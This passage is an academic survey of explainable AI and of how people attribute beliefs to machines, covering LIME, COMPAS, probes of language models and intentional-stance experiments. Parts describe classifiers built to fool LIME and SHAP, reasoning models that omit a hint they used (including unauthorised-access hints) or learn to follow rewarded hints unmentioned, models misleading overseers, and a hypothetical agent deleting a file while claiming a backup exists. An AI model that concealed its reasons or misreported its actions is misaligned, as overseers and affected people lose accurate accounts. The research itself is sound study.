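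Baum and colleagues want the system's explanation to cite its motivating reasons, meaning the information that led to the recommendation, whether or not it was true or relevant. Herbert can then find out whether he disagrees with the system about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about how much those facts should count. To do this, he needs to know how much weight each reason carried and whether one fact changed the significance of another.

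In another version of the example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as counting against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he couldn't tell which part of its reasoning he disagreed with. The insurance explanation about night driving has the same limitation, because the driver learns what would have changed the result but not how the factors combined.

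This account supports explanations that cite reasons, but it requires more than a list of beliefs. Zerilli's crude rules for the parole network conflicted in the case of a well-behaved 30-year-old who had committed a serious offence, and an overseer would need to know which rule counted for more.

Baum and colleagues also allow approximate explanations, taken from a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases. That fits poorly with their demand for the actual reasons. Suppose the explanation from the simpler model is April's short work history, but the real system responded to her race. Herbert will probably feel reassured and reject her. By their own account, he still wouldn't know what he was doing, though he would now appear well informed and open to blame.

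Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers have duties to consider properly the people they make decisions about, and that using an opaque system can violate these duties. If so, a good explanation afterwards may not make up for failing to consider someone properly at the time.

### Which uses survive?

Belief-desire explanations are most useful for criticising decisions. One bad reason can be enough to overturn a decision, as long as someone has checked that changing the cited factor would change the output. A good reason is much weaker evidence that a decision was sound, because a short explanation leaves things out. "It rated him high risk because of his four convictions" may be true even if his postcode also raised the score. An auditor who wants to rule out discrimination therefore has to test the factors the explanation omits.

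These explanations can also help an overseer resolve a disagreement with a machine if they include the weights. They are less useful for repairing a system or vouching for its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Where a simple model is just as accurate, there is little reason to rely on a post hoc explanation.

In most of these uses, the language of belief and desire is optional. Zerilli accepts that an explanation without it would serve just as well if it were as short and as predictive. A prisoner learns more from "Four convictions added 1.2 to his score" than from "the tool believes that people with four convictions are dangerous." Talk of goals is more useful for a language model agent, which may pursue something other than what its user asked for. But Zerilli assumes that the machine has no hidden motives, because he had in mind classifiers too simple to deceive anyone. With an agent,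 people have to check both the goals and the beliefs that an explanation cites.

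## Experiments comparing the reasons given with what the system computed

An explanation of a system's decision can be useless for predicting what the system will do next, or it can help people predict well while citing factors that had no influence on the decision. Researchers have looked for both failures, first in classifiers and then in language models, which write their own explanations. Some have also looked inside language models for states that match the beliefs people attribute to the models.

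### Fitting a simple model around one decision

Many of the classifier experiments used LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains one decision at a time and needs no access to the classifier's weights.

For a photograph, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the probability that the classifier gives to "wolf" for every copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of the visible patches, g, that comes close to those probabilities. The best weights are those that minimise

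Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy z, and π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like the original, so that close copies count for more. Limiting how many patches can have a weight keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a picture has only two patches, the animal and the snow, and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when the snow is visible and 0.1 when it isn't, whatever happens to the animal. Counting a visible patch as 1 and a grey one as 0, the sum that fits is

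g = 0.1 + 0.8 × snow + 0 × animal

The method does less well when one factor matters only in combination with another. Suppose a parole classifier gives a score of 1 to people who are under 21 and have an earlier conviction, and 0 to everyone else. If all four combinations count equally, the weighted sum that fits best is −0.25 + 0.5 × young + 0.5 × convicted. A reader would think that youth raises the score by itself, but it does so only for people with an earlier conviction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a simple sum may not be faithful to a complicated classifier, and noted that one can measure the fit and show it to users.

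"Why Should I Trust You?" first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to check, which used at most ten features for any decision. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features these classifiers used.

The wolf detector that Zerilli used as an example comes from the same paper. Its builders wanted a bad classifier that relied on snow, so they trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight decisions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered some questions, then answered them again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

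| Students who | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had thought of snow without any help, and no comparison group simply looked at the photographs twice. Still, the change is large, and it seems unlikely that a second look alone would have produced it. The case was easy, though, because the classifier had a single flaw, which involved a patch of the image that LIME could grey out. The method would fail on a classifier that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the sepia covers the whole photograph.

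In another experiment, people without machine learning expertise compared two classifiers that sorted documents as Christian or atheist. The first was right 94.0% of the time on documents from the same source as its training data, but it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in message headers. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on those documents. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. People who saw explanations usually picked the second, which was the right choice even though it had the lower score on the original test.

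These people judged which classifier would do better overall. Zerilli's standard is more demanding because it requires that people who know the explanation be able to predict new decisions. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Their participants studied a classifier's decisions with or without explanations, then predicted what it would do with new inputs or with altered versions of old ones. Few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME improved predictions for data in tables, and a method that compares each case with typical examples helped people predict the effect of alterations. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it had helped them.

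### Two facts instead of 137

Zerilli's claim that two facts can predict a risk tool's output rests on a study of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid found that a linear formula using only age and previous convictions was nearly equivalent to the tool, which they described as using 137 facts (*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, 2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that another formula, using seven facts, was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS.

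Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, disputed the number 137. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk. If so, replacing COMPAS with two facts is a much smaller simplification than the number 137 suggests, and Rudin's worry about typing errors is less serious. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is about 6% with six entries, compared with 73% with 130.

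equivant also suspected that the researchers had developed and tested the two-fact formula on the same records, which would make it look more accurate than it is. This objection is weak, because a formula with two weights and a constant has very little room to memorise the peculiarities of a large set of records.

Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but they found that algorithms beat people in three other datasets.

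All of these figures measure how well people and formulas predict reoffending, not how well they predict COMPAS's ratings. They are a good reason to consider using the simple formula. But a prisoner who wants to know why COMPAS rated him high risk would need a different experiment, in which someone changes the age or record entered for him and runs COMPAS again.

### When explanations disagree

Several other methods do the same job as LIME. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models to customers and managers. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same decision, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a loan refusal where the first method listed a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusing and the second listed it as a factor against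 refusing.

To measure the disagreement, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to several classifiers, including a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS's high and low risk ratings from seven facts about each defendant. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the seven facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

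Agreement was higher when the researchers compared only which facts each method placed in its top five. But two lists of five chosen at random from seven facts would share 71% of their entries on average, so a fairly high figure is little evidence that the methods agree. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, with each word as a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position.

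Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The toy parole score adds 0.3 for each conviction and subtracts 0.05 for each year of age. One common method, the gradient, measures how much the score would change if a fact increased by one unit, so it ranks convictions above age. Another method multiplies that figure by the fact's actual value. For the thirty-year-old with four convictions, it ranks age above convictions, because age lowers the score by 1.5 and convictions raise it by 1.2.

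| Method | Convictions | Age | More important fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.3 | −0.05 | Convictions |
| Gradient × value | 1.2 | −1.5 | Age |

Both rows are correct. One more conviction would change the score more than one more year would, but his thirty years have lowered the score by more than his four convictions have raised it. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently and strongly disagreed on the COMPAS data. A belief-desire explanation contains the same hidden ambiguity. "It rated him medium risk mainly because of his age" could be true or false depending on what "mainly" means, even if we know everything about the tool.

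For more complicated models, some of the explanations are probably wrong. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for simple linear models, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that different methods may be failing in different ways. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

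*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting engineers adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. This would spare people some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so engineers would still need to check the explanations against what the model does when its inputs are changed.

Developers can also deliberately build classifiers whose explanations hide the factor that matters. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built racist classifiers, including some on the COMPAS data, for which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, produced innocuous explanations. Both methods query a classifier with altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real person. A dishonest developer can therefore build a classifier that discriminates on realistic inputs and uses some harmless factor on the rest.

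Applying Zerilli's standard would often reveal this. An explanation that cites a harmless factor unrelated to race will predict real applicants' scores badly. But an auditor who checks it only against LIME's altered copies will find nothing wrong, because the harmless factor does determine the scores of those copies.

### Reasons that language models write for themselves

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and developers now train models to do this at length. Unlike a LIME explanation, the written steps can influence the answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such reasoning is already "pre-interpreted" because it consists of sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. In the best case, it would record what the model believed and wanted at each step, but he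 thinks the actual record is often inaccurate and probably leaves out a great deal.

Chalmers cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they rearranged the examples' options so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead justified (A) from the content of the question. An observer who believed this reasoning would not have expected reordering the examples' options to change the answer.

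Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, while others implied wrongdoing, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They took the cases where the model switched to the hinted option and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. They also corrected for switches that the hint probably hadn't caused, because models sometimes change their answers at random.

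Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is the more worrying result, because following the hint had become routine and someone reading the reasoning would almost never have learned of it.

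Both models are old, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The design also makes omissions more likely. A hint that points straight at an answer takes no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything down. With a long calculation, the model may need written steps to get the result, and those steps are then more likely to include what influenced the answer. But a prisoner's ethnicity or an applicant's accent is much more like the hint. A model could act on either without writing down any steps, and these are the factors that people most want an explanation to reveal.

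### Could the system be hiding its reasons?

Zerilli argued in 2022 that people can take a machine's reasons at face value because machine learning systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. The experiments with hints are stronger evidence against this inference than against its premise about motives. To deceive someone about a hint, a model would have to register that the hint had influenced it and aim to conceal this. But a model that has learned to write the sort of justification people usually give would also be likely to leave the hint out. Similarly, Johansson's participants weren't lying when they defended a choice of face they had never made.

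In some more direct tests, language models have misled their overseers in pursuit of a goal. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a language model is too simple to deceive, though this still seems true of a parole network.

The absence of a motive is not enough to support Zerilli's argument, however. An unintentionally false reason misleads a prisoner as much as a lie would. The racist classifiers built by Slack and colleagues had no motives, but their developers could have used them to deceive a regulator. People therefore need to ask about the motives of whoever built a classifier, and to check a language model's stated reasons even if they are confident that it has no motive to lie.

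### Must there be a belief inside?

Researchers can show that a model's stated reason is incomplete without looking inside the model, by adding a hint that changes its answer but that the stated reason omits. Some philosophers think researchers must still look inside to find out whether the model has beliefs, because they think a belief is a particular kind of inner state. Fodor held that a system represents something only if it has an inner state that stands for that thing and has causal powers of its own. If researchers found no inner states to match the beliefs attributed to a language model, Fodor would have to deny that it had those beliefs, but Dennett would not, because he required only that attributing the beliefs successfully predict the model's behavior.

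The best-known test of Fodor's condition involves Othello, a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves alone, without the rules or a board. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to identify from the network's internal activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

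That alone wouldn't satisfy Fodor. The activity might only preserve the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from that list. The researchers therefore edited the activity so that a square the probe had read as black would read as white. The model's next moves changed to suit the edited board, which is good evidence that the model was using this information about the board to choose its moves.

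The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues gave a less clear result. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal according to the map the researchers decoded from its activity. But about 87% were optimal in the real maze, so the true layout would have predicted the agent's moves slightly better than its supposed beliefs did. One reason may be that the researchers reduced a blurred map to a single best guess about where the agent and the goal were. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did, though allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

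Arghal and colleagues edited the activity to move the goal or the agent. The agent's choices changed only when they edited every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Editing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The map may therefore be a by-product of information that the agent uses in some other form. Fodor would want to know whether the agent uses the map itself, whereas Dennett could credit the agent with roughly accurate beliefs about the maze in either case.

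### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what researchers should look for when they search for beliefs inside a language model. They accept that on many theories beliefs need no inner representations, but they give practical reasons for looking inside. Researchers can't find out what a model believes by paying it for accurate forecasts, because it has no bank account, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that its behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Smolin and Wilder later succeeded with bets described in words, which suggests that behaviour reveals more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected.

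They look for a state with which the model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely. The more fully the state meets four conditions, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it should usually mark sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the marks should fit together logically, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change its mark.
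- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state in deciding what to write.

Requiring accuracy is a version of Davidson's principle of charity, since we start by assuming that the model is right about obvious matters. It also links the model's supposed beliefs to the success they are meant to explain. If that success had nothing to do with whether the beliefs were true, there would be little point in mentioning them.

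A probe's accuracy doesn't show that it detects truth, because many other properties go along with truth in any set of test sentences. A probe trained on well-established facts might have learned to recognise what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found a more basic failure in a probe developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probe was right about common facts more than 80% of the time, but the test sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probe on some other negated sentences.

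A simple calculation shows how a probe could do that badly. Suppose it responds only to whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together, and ignores the word "not". If it is right about 80% of the plain sentences, it will be wrong about 80% of their negations. On an equal mixture it scores

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

which is no better than guessing. Nobody should call what it detects a belief that Paris is the capital of France, because that belief ought to go with rejecting the negation.

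Coherence rules out this probe, but it is not enough by itself, because the sentences that are true in some fictional world are also consistent with one another. But researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that believes it is even should not also believe it is odd.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity separating true from false sentences can differ even between sentences about the same cities and their negations. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later work has overcome many of these problems. One group found a pattern that separates true from false sentences generally and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

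Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model might track the truth using a different method for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like state. Dennett's view handles such a model more naturally, because if its answers and decisions were coherent across subjects, they would support attributing beliefs to it however disorganized its internal workings were.

To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the model's performance suffers. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model is asked to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to keep off the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. The test is difficult because a model's behaviour also depends on its goals. A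 model with the goal of informing people and one with the goal of misleading them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a much larger version of this project, in which researchers would read all of a system's important attitudes from its inner workings. An attitude is a belief, a desire, a degree of confidence or any other state directed at a proposition, such as that it is raining. He calls the goal "thought logging". In his example, a chess program's log would record that it aims to win, is 80% confident that moving the queen to f8 will win, therefore aims to make that move, and makes it. A fuller log would also record which earlier attitudes were the reasons for later ones. Researchers could compare such a log with the reasons that the system gave.

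Most current methods find concepts rather than attitudes. If a model's activity contains the concepts of killing and of humans, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a whole proposition doesn't show the model's attitude toward it. A model that represents a war beginning may believe that it has begun, want it to begin, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

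Chalmers assesses the main methods against this aim:

- **Editing facts:** researchers found the layers that matter most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and changed them so that it answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit hadn't produced a very robust belief.
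- **Probes:** each ordinary probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, and they need to know the truth in order to train it. A log would also have to include thoughts that nobody had anticipated.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** these are networks that re-describe a model's activity in terms of a very large number of features, only a few of them active at once. One trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features with about 100 active at any moment, and just under half seemed to have a recognisable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it the model talked about the bridge obsessively. It is unclear how such features combine into propositions.

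None of these methods yet distinguishes goals from beliefs in any general way, and Chalmers doesn't expect a complete log soon. A description of a system's algorithm would often predict its behavior better than a log would, and he doesn't claim otherwise. But the description might be too long for anyone to follow, and it wouldn't give the system's reasons.

Chalmers's proposal shares something with both sides of the dispute between Fodor and Dennett. He follows the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed and wanted. Davidson had used only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers would use everything known about a system's computation, together with relevant facts about its surroundings, but he doesn't require beliefs to be separate items in the system. He accepts that even a thermostat represents the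 temperature and has a goal, as long as nobody takes this to imply that it has a mind.

### Why readings from inside still need behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers shouldn't start by looking for beliefs in a model's activity. They worry, among other things, that probes find what researchers have decided to look for. Probes of Othello-GPT, for example, gave very different results when researchers described the squares relative to the player whose turn it was instead of as black or white.

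Friedman and Duede's main objection uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, without believing it. Her acceptance would influence what she said and fit with her other assumptions, so a similar state in a language model could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance. Philosophers distinguish the two by what happens when circumstances change, since beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas what people accept depends on what is at stake.

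This objection is sound, but it weakens Chalmers's position less than it may seem to. He already holds that what a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it, and finding out how the system uses it requires observing its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use also refers to behaviour. The disagreement is mostly about where to begin and how many settings to test.

Behavioural evidence also has limits, as Armstrong and Mindermann's heater example showed, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file and writes that a backup exists. A probe might show that the agent's internal activity marks "there is a backup" as true, which would be some evidence that it wasn't lying. To find out whether the agent believed this or only assumed it to get on with the job, someone would have to give it the same task with a more important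 file and see whether it looked for the backup before deleting it.

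## Experiments on how people attribute minds and rationality to machines

Psychologists and engineers have tested, mostly with robots, whether people take the intentional stance towards machines. Datteri gives an example of why it matters how ordinary people understand machines. Someone deciding whether to put an assistive robot in an elderly aunt's flat has to predict what it will do there, and few people would do so by reading its code.

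### A slider between two descriptions

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues introduced the InStance questionnaire in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019). It has 34 short stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, each told in three photographs. For each story, participants move a slider between a mental description of the robot's behaviour and a mechanical one. In one story, iCub is playing cards with a person who looks away for a moment. The robot leans towards the person's cards and then returns to its place. Participants move the slider towards "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" or towards "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

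The researchers converted the slider's position into a score from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental). The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, gave an average score of 40.73, slightly towards the mechanical end. The averages for the 34 stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, and nine were above 50.

Marchesi and colleagues stress that the overall average was significantly above 0. That comparison means little, because the slider can't go below 0 and even a careless nudge raises the average. The nine stories that scored above 50 are better evidence that people sometimes prefer a mental description.

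In the scores Marchesi and colleagues published, the 11 stories with one person in them average about 54, and the 21 with the robot alone (or with only a human arm) average about 35. They concluded that it made no difference whether the robot was alone or with people, but their analysis looked at which stories' scores rose and fell together, not at which scores were higher. The stories differ in other ways too, so the difference in scores may be due to what the robot seems to be doing to the person.

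Among the 89 participants who had no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above, and individual answers tended towards the two ends of the slider. One explanation Marchesi and colleagues consider is that people have plenty of words for mindless things and for agents, but hardly any for things in between. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, propose an intermediate category. They think the intentional stance attributes too much to interactive machines and the design stance too little. Someone taking their "AI-stance" would treat a machine as acting for reasons, but only within the domain it was built for.

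Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed a successor to InStance in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, keeping the photographs and the two kinds of description. In both tests, people give a considered opinion about pictures. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* points out that this opinion may differ from how people react to a robot in front of them.

### A chair that seemed to run away

Terada, Shamoto and colleagues (2007), in *Intentional Artifacts*, put people in a room with a robot made from an ordinary aluminium chair fitted with wheels and a computer. The chair went through a sequence of simple movements, such as rolling forward or turning. In one condition, it made each movement half a second after the participant moved. In the other, it moved every five seconds whatever the participant did. Both conditions used the same sequence, which had been randomly generated beforehand.

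Participants then said which of Dennett's three stances they had taken. They were more likely to choose the intentional stance for the responsive chair than for the one that moved at regular intervals, which they described as moving at random. Some said the responsive chair was running away so that they couldn't sit on it. More participants said the chair's movements had a goal when it was responsive (75%) than when it was regular (44%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

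Timing alone was therefore enough to make people see an agent in a chair that was not trying to do anything. Such experiments show how people reason about machines but can't show whether a machine is rational. To find that out, even an interpretationist would need to know whether "it wants to get away" predicts the chair's next movement. It would not, because the direction of each movement was random.

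In an earlier experiment, one of the researchers steered the chair with a joystick from another room, trying to get 21 participants to sit down at a particular spot. Eleven of them said they had taken the intentional stance, seven the design stance and three the physical stance. When the chair dodged, those who reported the intentional stance kept trying to sit on it, while those who reported the design stance stopped and watched it. This suggests that the stance people take affects how they treat a machine, but the influence may run the other way, since chasing a chair for several minutes may make it natural to say that the chair had plans.

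### Playing against a person, a robot or a random number generator

Other researchers have looked for the intentional stance in the brain. Some regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, become more active when people work out what others believe and want, which psychologists call mentalising. In *How do we think machines think?* (2012), Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues scanned 18 men playing rock-paper-scissors. The men believed that their opponent was sometimes one of the experimenters, sometimes a small robot whose artificial intelligence took account of earlier games, and sometimes a computer choosing at random. The researchers had scripted the results, so the opponents differed only in what the men believed about them.

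The two mentalising regions responded more to the human than to the random computer, but they did not respond significantly more to the robot than to the random computer. Chaminade and colleagues concluded that the men had not taken the intentional stance towards the robot. Regions involved in attention and planning did respond to the robot, though less than to the human. The researchers suggested that the men may have had no clear idea of how an artificial intelligence works. People who now use chatbots every day might respond differently.

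Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, objected that experiments in this field had not separated the effect of an opponent being human from the effect of it using a strategy. The human opponent was always a strategist, so either factor might explain why people responded differently to the human and to a simple computer. The researchers told 24 students that they were playing four opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, a program that analysed their play, and a program following a script. All the moves were again random.

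The belief that an opponent was an active player engaged a wide network of mentalising regions, whether the opponent was a person or a program. The belief that it was human engaged only a smaller part of this network. This fits Dennett's account well, because he thought the intentional stance suits anything rational enough, whatever it is made of. The objection doesn't fully explain the earlier result, though, since Chaminade and colleagues had also presented their robot as a strategist. The samples were so small that finding an effect in one experiment but not the other may not be a real conflict.

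Neither experiment shows that the participants expected a strictly rational opponent. The safest way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability, because anyone who follows a pattern can be beaten. An ideally rational opponent would therefore play like the random number generator. The participants looked for a pattern, so they were crediting their opponents with a strategy they could discover and defeat.

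### Following a robot's eyes

People tend to look where others are looking, and experimenters can measure this without asking participants for their opinions. Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (*I See What You Mean*, 2012) showed participants a face that glanced to the left or right. A letter then appeared on one side, and participants pressed a key to identify it. The glance did not predict where the letter would appear, but people were still slightly faster when the face had looked towards it. The table gives this advantage in milliseconds. Total response times were about 450 milliseconds.

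| What the researchers told participants | Photograph of a woman | Photograph of a robot |
|---|---|---|
| They would see a human and a robot | 14 | 5 |
| They would see a human, and a robot whose eyes a person controlled | 14 | 15 |
| They would see a mannequin and a robot | 4 | 4 |

The photographs were the same throughout, so the differences between the rows must come from what participants believed. But the robot's glance had its full effect only when people thought a person was directing it. They may have been responding to that person's intentions without attributing any to the robot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that beliefs about minds influence attention, but weaker evidence about when people attribute minds to machines.

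*The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025) similarly found that when an on-screen agent's glances were ambiguous, participants were more likely to think it was trying to tell them something if they believed a person controlled it than if they believed an AI did.

Experience with a robot may reduce this difference. In earlier experiments with iCub, the robot's glance directed people's attention only if it had first made eye contact with them. In *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention when interacting with a social robot*, participants first shared an experience with the robot meant to make them see it as an agent. Afterwards, its glance directed their attention even when it had avoided eye contact. The researchers suggest that participants had come to treat looking away as deliberate too.

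### What people say and what they believe

A participant who says that iCub was trying to cheat may not believe it. Datteri explains that Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke distinguish the mental states people attribute to robots from those they think robots really have. People say that a computer "didn't want to start" without supposing that it had a choice. Participants may also be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they think a robot has a mind, or may choose a mental description because it makes a better story.

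The distinction is awkward for anyone studying Dennett's theory, because a person can sincerely take the intentional stance towards something while having no view about whether it has a mind. Datteri thinks InStance can't separate this kind of attribution from real belief, but that researchers using it seldom need to. They would need to if they wanted to know how a parole board will treat a score. A board member who says "the tool thinks he's dangerous" as shorthand for a sum of points can still ask which points went into it, while one who believes the tool has judged the man may defer to it.

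These experiments did not measure trust or blame. Strasser and Wilby worry about blame because some philosophers hold that anything that can act intentionally can be responsible for what it does. People who describe a machine in mental terms might then blame it for harm that its makers caused. Dennett kept a separate "personal stance" for treating something as a moral being. Researchers could easily test whether mental descriptions shift blame by describing the same harmful decision to two groups, in terms of beliefs for one and weights for the other, and asking both who was at fault.

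People's beliefs about a chatbot may affect their responses less than beliefs did in the gaze experiments. Macrine (2026) observes that people go on describing language models as knowing and wanting things even when they know that the models have no inner life. Macrine attributes this to human evolution, during which only living creatures with something at stake could converse fluently and respond to what others did, so the brain treats fluent conversation as a sign of such a creature. If this is right, people will respond to a chatbot's conversation in much the same way whatever they believe about it, and changing its design will do more good than educating its users.

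This is a hypothesis, and the gaze experiments give some reason to doubt it, because a sentence of instruction changed how people responded to the same face. But a photograph of a face glancing sideways is a much weaker signal than a conversation. A fair test would vary both how fluently a chatbot talks and what participants believe about it.

Dennett came to fear how easily people take the intentional stance. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he warned that technology companies were making programs that could pass for human beings. He thought that hardly anyone, expert or not, could resist treating a sensible-sounding program as a person, and that the program's owners could exploit this. He compared such programs to counterfeit money and called for laws against making them or passing them on, along with a marking system like the one that protects banknotes.

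The warning is compatible with Dennett's theory. Someone can predict a chatbot's answers very well from the intentional stance and still wrongly think a human is giving them. Labels would correct that mistake, though if Macrine's hypothesis is right, they would barely change how people feel and act during the conversation.

### The missing half of the intentional stance

Datteri's main complaint about this research is that it studies only half of what Dennett described, testing whether people attribute mental states to machines but not whether they use those states to predict behavior. In InStance, participants judge whether iCub wanted to see the cards, but not whether someone who wants to see the cards, and believes that the other player isn't looking, can be expected to lean over. In other questionnaires, they judge whether a face looks as if it has a mind, or whether the agent would feel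 pain if it fell. In the scanning and gaze experiments, researchers told participants what they were facing and assumed that they would adopt the right stance.

He also doubts that the two ends of the slider are real alternatives. In another InStance story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The mental description is that iCub understood that she wanted the ball, and the mechanical one is that it tracked her hand movements. But tracking a hand arguably requires an inner state that represents where the hand is, so people who choose the mechanical description may also be attributing a kind of mental state. Marchesi and colleagues asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate the draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The supposedly mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, and the researchers then rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs. A person may also believe both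 that iCub really was trying to cheat and that it did so mechanically, by a fixed rule.

Datteri recommends an older experiment on infants as a better model. György Gergely and colleagues reported it in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). One group of infants repeatedly watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a target. Another group saw the ball follow the same curve, but with the obstacle off to one side, behind the ball, so the detour was pointless. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed both groups the ball going straight to the target or taking the curve again.

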